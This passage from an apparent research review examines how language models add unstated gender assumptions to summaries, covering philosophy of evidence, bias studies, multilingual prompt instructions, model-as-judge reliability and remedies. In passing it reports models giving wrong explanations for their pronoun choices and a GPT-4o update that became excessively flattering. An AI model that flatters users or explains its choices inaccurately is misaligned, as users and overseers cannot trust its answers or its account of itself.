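A wrong pronoun is a fairly minor mistake in a comic rewrite of a note about shower rails, but it could be a serious one in an asylum file or a care record, because other people will act on the document. A developer whose model follows one policy for both has in effect given both mistakes the same relative weight, even if nobody at the company discussed it. Rudner thought that ignoring judgments about how serious a mistake would be made science less objective, because scientists would then make them haphazardly.

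Rudner's critics replied that scientists need only state how probable a hypothesis is, and can let others decide whether to rely on it. Rudner answered that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. That is true, but a small error in the probability, such as confusing 85% with 88%, usually does less damage than treating 85% as certain.

A model that followed the critics' advice would write "the social worker, who is probably a woman". This is honest about the guess, but hardly anyone would want it in a summary, and English has no pronoun that means "probably she". In practice, the model has to assert a gender or leave it out. Other critics hold that values should affect only what people do, not what they believe. That doesn't help much here either, because writing a pronoun for someone else to read is an action.

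### Can a guess about a person need stronger evidence?

Some philosophers argue that the moral stakes affect what it is reasonable to believe about a person, as well as what it is wise to do. The standard example of this view, called moral encroachment, is a real incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where nearly all the attendants and very few of the members were Black. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party there when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat, although all the attendants wore uniforms.

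In a similar example from Basu, a club has about 500 guests, five of them Black, and 50 staff, all Black. Agnes sees a well-dressed Black man standing near the coat check and concludes that he works there. Since 50 of the 55 Black people at the club are staff, the probability that she is right is about 91%, slightly higher than the chance of rain that made the barbecue a bad idea in the earlier example.

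Basu argues that Agnes's belief is still unjustified. Evidence justifies a belief only if it makes the belief likely enough, and the threshold rises with the stakes. Someone who dislikes nuts can rely on a waiter who is "pretty sure" that a dish contains none, but someone with a deadly allergy can't. For Basu, the stakes include the risk of wronging another person.

By the formula above, 91% is enough unless a mistake is at least ten times as bad as a right guess is good. But Basu thinks the belief would be objectionable however strong the statistics were. Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* also challenges the common view that a racist belief wrongs someone only if it rests on a distortion or a fallacy. If even a correct guess can wrong the person, *b* is negative, and no probability is high enough.

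Bolinger reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. One guest who mistakes Franklin for an attendant does little harm. But when many people draw the same conclusion from a visible trait, the same group suffers the mistake repeatedly, and its members lose chances to have others recognize their status. So a person whose guess adds to this pattern has a stronger reason not to make it than someone whose guess rests on a theory nobody else shares.

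This argument applies especially well to a language model, because one model can repeat the same guess for millions of users. A model that calls every American engineer "he" will have an average error rate of 15%, but that average hides the fact that the model is wrong about every woman.

Bolinger also distinguishes how probable evidence makes a claim from how strongly the evidence supports it. Owning 90% of the buses in a town isn't enough to make the Blue Bus Company liable for a bus accident, but testimony from an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time may be. Similarly, if a nurse writes "I finally got my beard trimmed", that remark is better grounds for choosing a pronoun than the share of women in nursing, even if both make the guess equally probable, because it is evidence about that particular nurse rather than nurses in general.

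Some guesses are harmless on this view. In one of Bolinger's examples, Franklin goes to a Halloween party dressed as a member of staff. A guest who gives him her coat check and demands her coat does nothing wrong, because he chose clothes with a well-known meaning. A writer who calls someone "Mrs." also gives a signal with a well-known meaning. In another example, a bored guest walks towards a man who might be an attendant, knowing that a missing name badge will reveal any mistake before they speak. Someone reading a summary on a lock screen has no such safeguard unless they open the message.

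Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* defends the opposing view, evidentialism, which holds that only the evidence determines whether a belief is justified. In Gardiner's example, a consultant who knows that almost every woman at a firm is an administrative assistant sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is one. This is an ordinary mistake in reasoning, because the statistics support only the belief that she is *probably* an assistant. Similarly, if 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, the evidence supports only the belief that a yellow bird probably died, and no moral question arises.

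Gardiner adds that moral encroachment can lead to odd combinations of beliefs. For example, a teacher might believe that half the class will do better than average but refuse to form any belief about the other half, which may be kind but isn't rational.

The dispute makes little practical difference for pronouns. A model that calls a nurse "she" because most nurses are women states the gender as fact, which goes beyond the evidence by Gardiner's standard. Basu and Bolinger would also object, at least when a mistake could hurt someone. They might disagree with Gardiner about "probably a woman", but models rarely write that.

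The main examples also concern race and status, and calling a male nurse "she" isn't demeaning in the way that treating a guest as a servant is. The case for a higher threshold is stronger when a guess could misgender a transgender person, or when the guess is about which of two clients tested positive.

### Do models follow the real proportions?

The case for guessing assumes that a model's guesses match reality. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested this on four unnamed models from early 2023. They wrote 15 sentence patterns such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift", then swapped the jobs and the pronouns to make 60 sentences. They gave each sentence to each model three times and asked who was late.

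On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". But when the researchers gave clearer evidence by adding names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models chose the person whose name matched the pronoun at least 97% of the time, even when this went against the stereotype.

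The researchers compared these choices with US job statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Pronoun | Agreement with people's ratings | Agreement with job statistics |
|---|---|---|
| "He" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "She" | 0.49 | 0.46 |

If there were no ties, the figures for "he" would mean that the models ordered about 84% of job pairs as the ratings do, and 75% as the statistics do. For "she", the difference is too small to mean much. The researchers also picked the jobs by their ratings, which may have made the ratings fit better. Still, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in stories by ten later models, so models probably do follow perceptions more closely than facts.

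The 2023 models also exaggerated the differences between jobs, though only for women. With "she", they chose stereotypically female jobs more often, and stereotypically male ones less often, than either the ratings or the statistics would predict.

A model can exaggerate in this way even if it has learned the right proportions. Suppose that women are 90% of nurses and 45% of doctors (invented figures), and that a nurse and a doctor are equally likely to be late. If "she" was late, the chance that she is the nurse is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45), or two in three. A model that always gives its best guess will answer "the nurse" every time and be wrong a third of the time. If the model is meant to guess only when its chance of being right is at least 90%, it should answer that the sentence doesn't settle the question.

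The models pointed out the ambiguity in only 5% of their first answers. When the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person instead, three models mostly agreed that it could, in 64%, 82% and 85% of cases, but the fourth answered no 72% of the time. One model had named a single person in over 99% of its first answers, yet called the sentence ambiguous in more than 80% of its explanations. The follow-up question hints at the answer, so some of this agreement may be compliance. Even so, these models could describe the ambiguity but rarely did so unless asked.

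The models' explanations for their choices were often wrong. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "she" can't go home before the grading is finished. A model said "she" was the teaching assistant because the pronoun refers to the closest noun. When the pronoun was "he", it gave the same reason for choosing the professor, which really is the closest noun. Another explanation suggested that "he" might be a fashion model's unmentioned husband, but the models never invented a wife.

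AI Forensics' audit of Apple's model seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to The Decoder, a plot in the audit shows that the model's choices "almost perfectly mirror" the real share of women in each profession. But The Decoder doesn't give a correlation, and a model can rank the jobs correctly even if it exaggerates every difference between them. Popular beliefs about who does which job also resemble the statistics, so a model can match both fairly well.

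Matching the real proportions of men and women is a poor defence, because many individual pronouns can still be wrong. If 90% of nurses are women, and a model writes "she" for 90% of nurses at random and "he" for the rest, it would be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. It would be right in 90% of cases if it always wrote "she".

In a more recent study, a model moved away from the statistics during training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* tested versions of OLMo 3 7B by having them write about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender. The models made the worker a woman more often than 2025 US employment figures would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

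Every stage of post-training increased this tendency. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the pretrained model's workers had been women, the share after reinforcement learning would be about 76%. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, a difference the researchers consider too small to explain the change. They had deliberately included in their study some mostly male jobs that the pretrained model gave to women, but that model also overstated women's share in nearly all of a wider set of 84 occupations.

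It isn't clear which proportions a model should follow. As Bolinger points out, each person belongs to many groups, and the probabilities differ from group to group. The share of women among nurses may differ between a children's ward and an army hospital, and a short message rarely reveals where the nurse works. Kotek and colleagues also object to the idea that models may simply reflect society. Women are scarce in some jobs partly because of past barriers, and repeating the pattern can help preserve it.

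### What journalists do when they don't know

Journalists often write about people they have never met. The Trans Journalists Association's *Stylebook and Coverage Guide* tells them, "don't guess anyone's gender identity or pronouns". It advises them to ask and, if they can't find out, to use singular "they" or write around the pronoun, depending on the publication. Columbia Journalism Review also advises reporters never to assume someone's pronouns.

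In *Tips for navigating uncertain gender identity during breaking news*, the association gives the example of someone whose driver's licence is marked "F" but whose social media profile lists "he/him". The person could be a transgender man, a transgender woman, a non-binary person or someone making a joke. The association recommends reporting the two facts without drawing a conclusion, or leaving gender out until the reporter has verified it.

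By one account, Laurie Capitelli, a city councilman in Berkeley, answered everything by email, and nearly every new reporter at the student newspaper called him a woman in their first story. Someone eventually put up signs in the newsroom saying he was a man, but some reporters still got it wrong. Much like a model summarizing a message, the reporters had only a name and some text to go on. Someone named Laurie may well have been more likely to be a woman, but that guess was wrong every time for Capitelli.

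Unlike a reporter, a model that summarizes a notification usually can't contact the person, but the stylebook's advice for when a reporter can't determine someone's pronouns works just as well for a model. The stylebook also warns against using neutral pronouns for someone who uses only "he" or "she", so its advice isn't a rule against gendered words in general.

These norms come from an organization that works to improve coverage of transgender people, and newsrooms may be less strict. They also apply to published news, where a mistake can reach many readers and require a correction.

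### What an added pronoun reveals about a model

The details a model adds show how likely a guess must be before the model states it as fact, and this implicit threshold can be low. Suppose the next word is "she" with probability 45%, "they" with 30% and "he" with 25%. Software that always picks the most probable word will write "she". If the probabilities of "she" and "he" roughly reflect how likely each gender is, the chance that the person is a woman is 45/70, or 64%. By the formula above, a guess at 64% makes sense only if a wrong guess does less than 1.8 times as much harm as a right guess does good. Probably nobody chose that ratio, which results from the model's training and the rule for picking words.

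Omissions are informative too. Apple's model mentioned a character's race much less often when the character was White than when the character was Asian, so being White is more often an unstated assumption in its summaries.

None of this shows that a model believes nurses are women or intends to stereotype anyone. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations they collected were only probable continuations of the text and did not reflect true reasoning, so a false explanation is not evidence that the model lied.

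In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu distinguishes moral encroachment, the demand for stronger evidence when a mistake would be serious, from the claim that a belief can itself wrong someone. The second claim may not apply to a language model, because a belief can wrong someone only if somebody holds it. But the demand for stronger evidence does apply to developers, because they can change how readily a model turns a likely guess into a statement about a real person.

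## What reduces the additions, and what does each remedy cost?

In the largest test so far, instructions in the prompt removed most gender assumptions from summaries without making the summaries worse. They did less to prevent outright mistakes about gender, and the right instructions depend on the language. Fiction needs a different remedy, because neutral wording can leave stories with almost no female characters.

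### Instructions written with native speakers

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) presents instructions for 42 languages and dialects that developers can add to a model's prompt. The researchers, all at Microsoft, began with a style guide for inclusive writing in each language. They asked ten native speakers per language how far they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 to 5 (the average was 4.2), and revised the instructions in response.

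The researchers then tested the instructions on summaries of meetings. GPT-4o wrote transcripts in each language from the same 20 scenarios, such as a man, a woman and a person of unclear gender discussing the launch of a soap brand. Native speakers corrected the transcripts, and GPT-4o summarized each one with and without the instructions. To save money, the researchers had three native speakers per language judge the summaries in only 27 of the languages.

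The judges looked for gender assumptions, which are the same as gendering, and gender mistakes, which are misgendering.

| Native speakers' judgments | Without instructions | With instructions | Languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| Average quality, out of 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

Assumptions fell in almost every language, but mistakes fell in only about half. Mistakes became more common in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian. Sitaram and colleagues call these increases slight in their main text, but call the Russian one "very large" in a chart caption. With 20 transcripts per language, one extra bad summary raises the rate by five percentage points, so the small increases may be due to chance, though the Russian one is harder to explain that way.

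The researchers don't explain the increases. The model may have used masculine forms as neutral ones, which speakers of several languages said was common, and the judges may have counted these as mistakes when the person was a woman.

The 70% is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary summaries. Both versions of the prompt included the instruction to "specify the gender of all participants first", so GPT-4o had to guess or mark the gender as unknown. The researchers don't mention this requirement as a limitation. It may also explain the gender mistakes in Hungarian, which has no gendered pronouns. Without it, the instructions might leave fewer than 24% of summaries with an assumption, but there would also be fewer assumptions to remove.

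The test also combined the detailed instructions with a general request to avoid gender mistakes and assumptions. The researchers didn't test that request by itself, so a developer deciding whether to pay for work with native speakers can't tell how much that work contributed.

Finally, the transcripts were synthetic, and the only model tested was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models may make fewer assumptions even without instructions, or may follow the instructions better.

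### When neutral wording is ungrammatical or political

English speakers rated their style guide 4.7 on average. English has singular "they" as a fallback, while other languages have no equally accepted solution.

German speakers disagreed mostly about the asterisk in words like "Kolleg*innen" (colleagues), which some writers use to include everyone because the ordinary plural is masculine. The style guide recommended this, and speakers from Germany and Switzerland gave it only 3.7 and 3.8. Some supported it, while others pointed out that the council regulating German spelling hasn't accepted it. The researchers' compromise was that the model should use the asterisk sparingly, and only if the user already had. Otherwise, it should choose neutral words, such as "Personen" (people).

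Croatian scored 3.9, and people objected on both grounds. Many thought that neutral wording would produce malformed sentences. One compared it to installing "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson" and predicted that even a perfect linguistic solution would anger some people.

Hebrew had one of the lowest scores, 3.4. Writers can use a dot or a dash to make a word neutral, but one speaker said neither was acceptable and both could make a text harder to read. A developer who simply translated an English rule about neutral wording could therefore get sentences that look wrong in Hebrew and politically partisan in German.

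Neutrality is easy in some languages. Japanese speakers use nouns more than pronouns, and Welsh speakers, who rated their guide 4.8, said neutral constructions were simple. Instructions like these will need updating as opinions change. The neutral Swedish pronoun "hen" was proposed in 1966. Some media outlets had banned it by 2012, but it is now in the dictionary.

Ten speakers per language is also a small sample, and 76% of the participants had some training in linguistics. Other readers might care less about grammar and more about whether a sentence sounds natural.

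### Can another model check the summaries?

Paying three people to judge every summary is expensive, so developers often use a model as the judge. Sitaram and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of the native speakers, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On assumptions, the people scored 0.82 with one another, but GPT-4o scored 0.42 with them. On mistakes, GPT-4o scored 0.14.

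The table shows roughly what these scores mean in practice. It assumes that both judges flag summaries at the study's average rates, 47% for assumptions and 20% for mistakes.

| Judges | Kappa | Same verdict | Problems found by one that the other also finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, on assumptions | 0.82 | 91% | 90% |
| People and GPT-4o, on assumptions | 0.42 | 71% | 69% |
| People and GPT-4o, on mistakes | 0.14 | 72% | 31% |

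Chance alone would produce agreement on 68% of summaries, because most contain no gender mistake, so agreement on 72% is only slightly better than chance. On these assumptions, GPT-4o would miss about two thirds of the mistakes that people found, and about two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

A judge like this can show whether assumptions are becoming more or less common overall. In every language, GPT-4o found fewer of them with the instructions, close to what people found. But GPT-4o isn't accurate enough to approve individual summaries, and it can be badly wrong about mistakes. In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, it reported fewer mistakes where people saw more, so a company that relied on it would have released the Russian instructions as an improvement.

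GPT-4o also confused the two problems in earlier versions of the test, counting assumptions as mistakes, so the researchers had to repeat the definition in its prompt. When it compared the quality of two summaries, its choice depended on which one came first. It was also judging its own writing, which could be a weakness because a model that assumes a doctor is a man may not flag "he" as an addition.

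A simpler check is to search the output for gendered words that aren't in the source. In Gemini's rewrite of the note about the social worker, this would catch "lady" but miss "her presence", because the note already uses "her" for the grandmother. Either kind of automatic check can help find suspicious cases, but people still need to read a sample in each language.

### Can training fix the problem?

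Instructions work only when someone adds them to the prompt, and most people who ask for a summary won't think of it. Training could teach models to avoid these additions without being told, but the published tests cover small models and related tasks, not whether models add facts to summaries.

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models inferred emotions from captions about men or women. For Mistral 7B, changing the prompt didn't remove the gender patterns. Further training left no statistically significant gender difference for any emotion, although a small one could still exist. The failure of prompting seems to conflict with Sitaram and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ because a model can leave gender out of a summary, whereas this test required it to name an emotion.

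The kind of training matters too. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B describe workers with both agentic and communal words, so that an engineer could be caring as well as ambitious. Training the model to imitate 750 balanced examples worked, but training it on pairs of better and worse answers didn't, probably because pairs only train a model to prefer one answer to another, while every balanced example contains both kinds of word. Training on pairs may also fail to remove unstated assumptions. If people choose the better of two summaries for reasons unrelated to an added "she", training on their choices won't teach the model to stop adding it.

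Training on gender-neutral text can also add a way to misgender people without removing the male default. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) examines versions of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained on text with neutral nouns and singular "they" in place of gendered words. The models became so likely to use "they" that they did so even when the text had indicated a gender. Yet after neutral nouns, masculine references were still the most likely.

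Another approach changes the model's internal activity as it writes. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) describes steering Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with seven to eight billion parameters towards gendered or neutral text by changing individual neurons. The researchers acknowledge that some of the neurons they selected, especially for neutral text, may not be specific to gender, so changing them could have other effects. The method also requires the ability to change the model's internal workings, which ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

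A more direct fix would be to train a model on source texts paired with faithful summaries. Some sources should state a person's gender and others should leave it open, so that the model learns to follow the source instead of always writing "they".

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidelines for their models' behaviour. Some of their general rules could cover unstated assumptions.

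Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. The social worker's case differs because the user's intention is clear and the missing fact is about somebody else.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists two headings from an earlier version of the Spec that are closer to the problem, "Uphold fairness" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Read broadly, the second means that a model that wrote "she" for the social worker should at least say it was guessing. But this rule was only a guideline, so a user's request could implicitly override it. A request for a funny rewrite might well do so, since a disclaimer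 would spoil the joke.

OpenAI's post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a version organized around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. The new version also has a default about following relevant social norms and drops much of the detailed style guidance.

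More attention to context could help or hurt. If a user has mentioned a colleague's pronouns, the model should use them. But names and jobs are also context, and a model that relies on them too readily will guess more. Social norms don't always settle the matter either, as the dispute over the German asterisk shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so it may not change much here.

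Anthropic wants its Claude models to be honest, which is a reason for them not to present a guess as a fact. But this general rule doesn't settle whether writing "she" for a nurse is dishonest or just ordinary English.

A rule against stereotypes doesn't necessarily stop a model from assuming someone's gender. ConductAtlas' *Bias evaluation to avoid stereotypes in content* (2026) records that OpenAI's safety overview mentioned "rigorously evaluating content to avoid reinforcing biases or stereotypes". A model that chose "he" or "she" at random for every nurse could pass a test for stereotypes while still inventing a gender each time.

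Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models didn't yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's rules discouraged this. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it follows a rule about unstated assumptions.

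### Does neutral wording erase women?

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording can make bias in fiction worse. They call the neutrality of their animal stories a "band-aid fix" that hides the male default. They say it also does little for non-binary people, because the models hardly ever used "they". When fewer characters are visibly women, girls and women have fewer characters to recognize themselves in, and other readers have fewer chances to imagine women's and girls' lives.

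Part of their evidence is that the models used neutral wording unevenly. In stories set by a river, the models avoided gender for 99% of birds and 89% of cats, compared with 64% and 53% in stories by people. The researchers describe birds and cats as the two most feminine animals in the human stories. For dogs, the models avoided gender less often than people did (36% versus 43%). Neutral wording thus seems to have replaced female characters more than male ones.

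Neutral wording didn't create the preference for male characters. If a model writes 30 male and 10 female animals, and half of each become neutral, 15 male and 5 female animals remain, which is still three males for each female. Telling the models to be less neutral could backfire. If they kept assigning genders in the same proportions, 19 of every 20 newly gendered animals would be male.

Finkley and colleagues instead recommend training models to distribute genders more equally among characters, but they didn't test this. They only speculate that developers made the models neutral on purpose, and they didn't compare the animal characters with human ones.

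Their conclusion is also too broad if it includes summaries. They want developers to stop treating neutrality as the desired default "in all ambiguous contexts". That makes sense for an invented bear, which has no gender until the writer chooses one. But the social worker is a real person, and if he is a man, calling him "she" does not improve the representation of women.

Neutral wording can also be wrong in a summary when the source states a gender. If a colleague correctly calls a transgender woman "she" and the summary uses "they", the summary omits important information. Sitaram and colleagues count neutral wording as misgendering when the model has access to the person's preferred gendered pronouns, and Kotek and colleagues would amend ProText's rule for such cases. A better rule for summaries is therefore to keep what the source says, including any stated gender.

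### Choosing a remedy for each task

The best remedy depends on whether the person is real, whether the user can answer a question, and whether the language allows neutral wording. All but the last of the examples below are possible rewrites of the part of the note where the social worker says the funds could go towards an extension. The last example comes from an imagined story.

| Remedy | Example | Main cost | Best for |
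|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the source's wording | "The social worker said the funds could go towards the extension." | Repetition in longer texts | Summaries, records and most rewrites |
| Omit the person | "The funds could go towards the extension." | Readers don't know who said so | Notifications and headlines |
| Ask the user | "Which pronoun should I use for the social worker?" | A delay, and the user may not know | Letters and translations |
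| Flag the guess | "She (the note doesn't give the social worker's gender) said the funds could go towards the extension." | Clumsy, and readers may still remember "she" | Translations that require a gender |
| Vary the output | "The social worker took off his coat and measured the shower." (Another run might have "her" or "their".) | Someone has to choose the proportions | Fiction and invented profiles |

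Copying the source's wording is the safest choice for a summary, because it keeps a stated gender and leaves an unstated one open. It also meets the strict threshold for guessing in a care record. Leaving details out works well in a single line, but it shouldn't remove facts that matter. GPT-5's plot summary dropped the word "lesbian", which makes a later mistake more likely.

A chatbot can ask the user about a person's gender, but a phone that summarizes notifications can't stop to ask about each one. Questions about every unnamed person would soon irritate users, so it makes more sense to ask only when the answer affects the text and the user probably knows it, as when someone wants a letter about their own doctor translated into Italian. If the user doesn't know, the model can offer both the masculine and feminine forms or add a note beside the translation, where it interrupts less than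 it would mid-sentence.

For fiction, a developer could have the software choose the main character's gender at random and add it to the prompt before the model starts writing, so the choice wouldn't depend on the model's default. The user's request should always take priority over the random choice. The developer would still have to decide whether half of all fictional carpenters should be women or whether the share should match the workforce. Changing the pronoun also doesn't change the rest of the story, which could still focus on a female carpenter's feelings where it would focus on a male carpenter's plans.

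The same method is riskier for culture. Picking a country at random would set some stories outside America, but the models' stories about Norway suggest that many would rely on national clichés such as fjords. Varying culture well requires different plots, names and everyday details, and readers from those places to check them.
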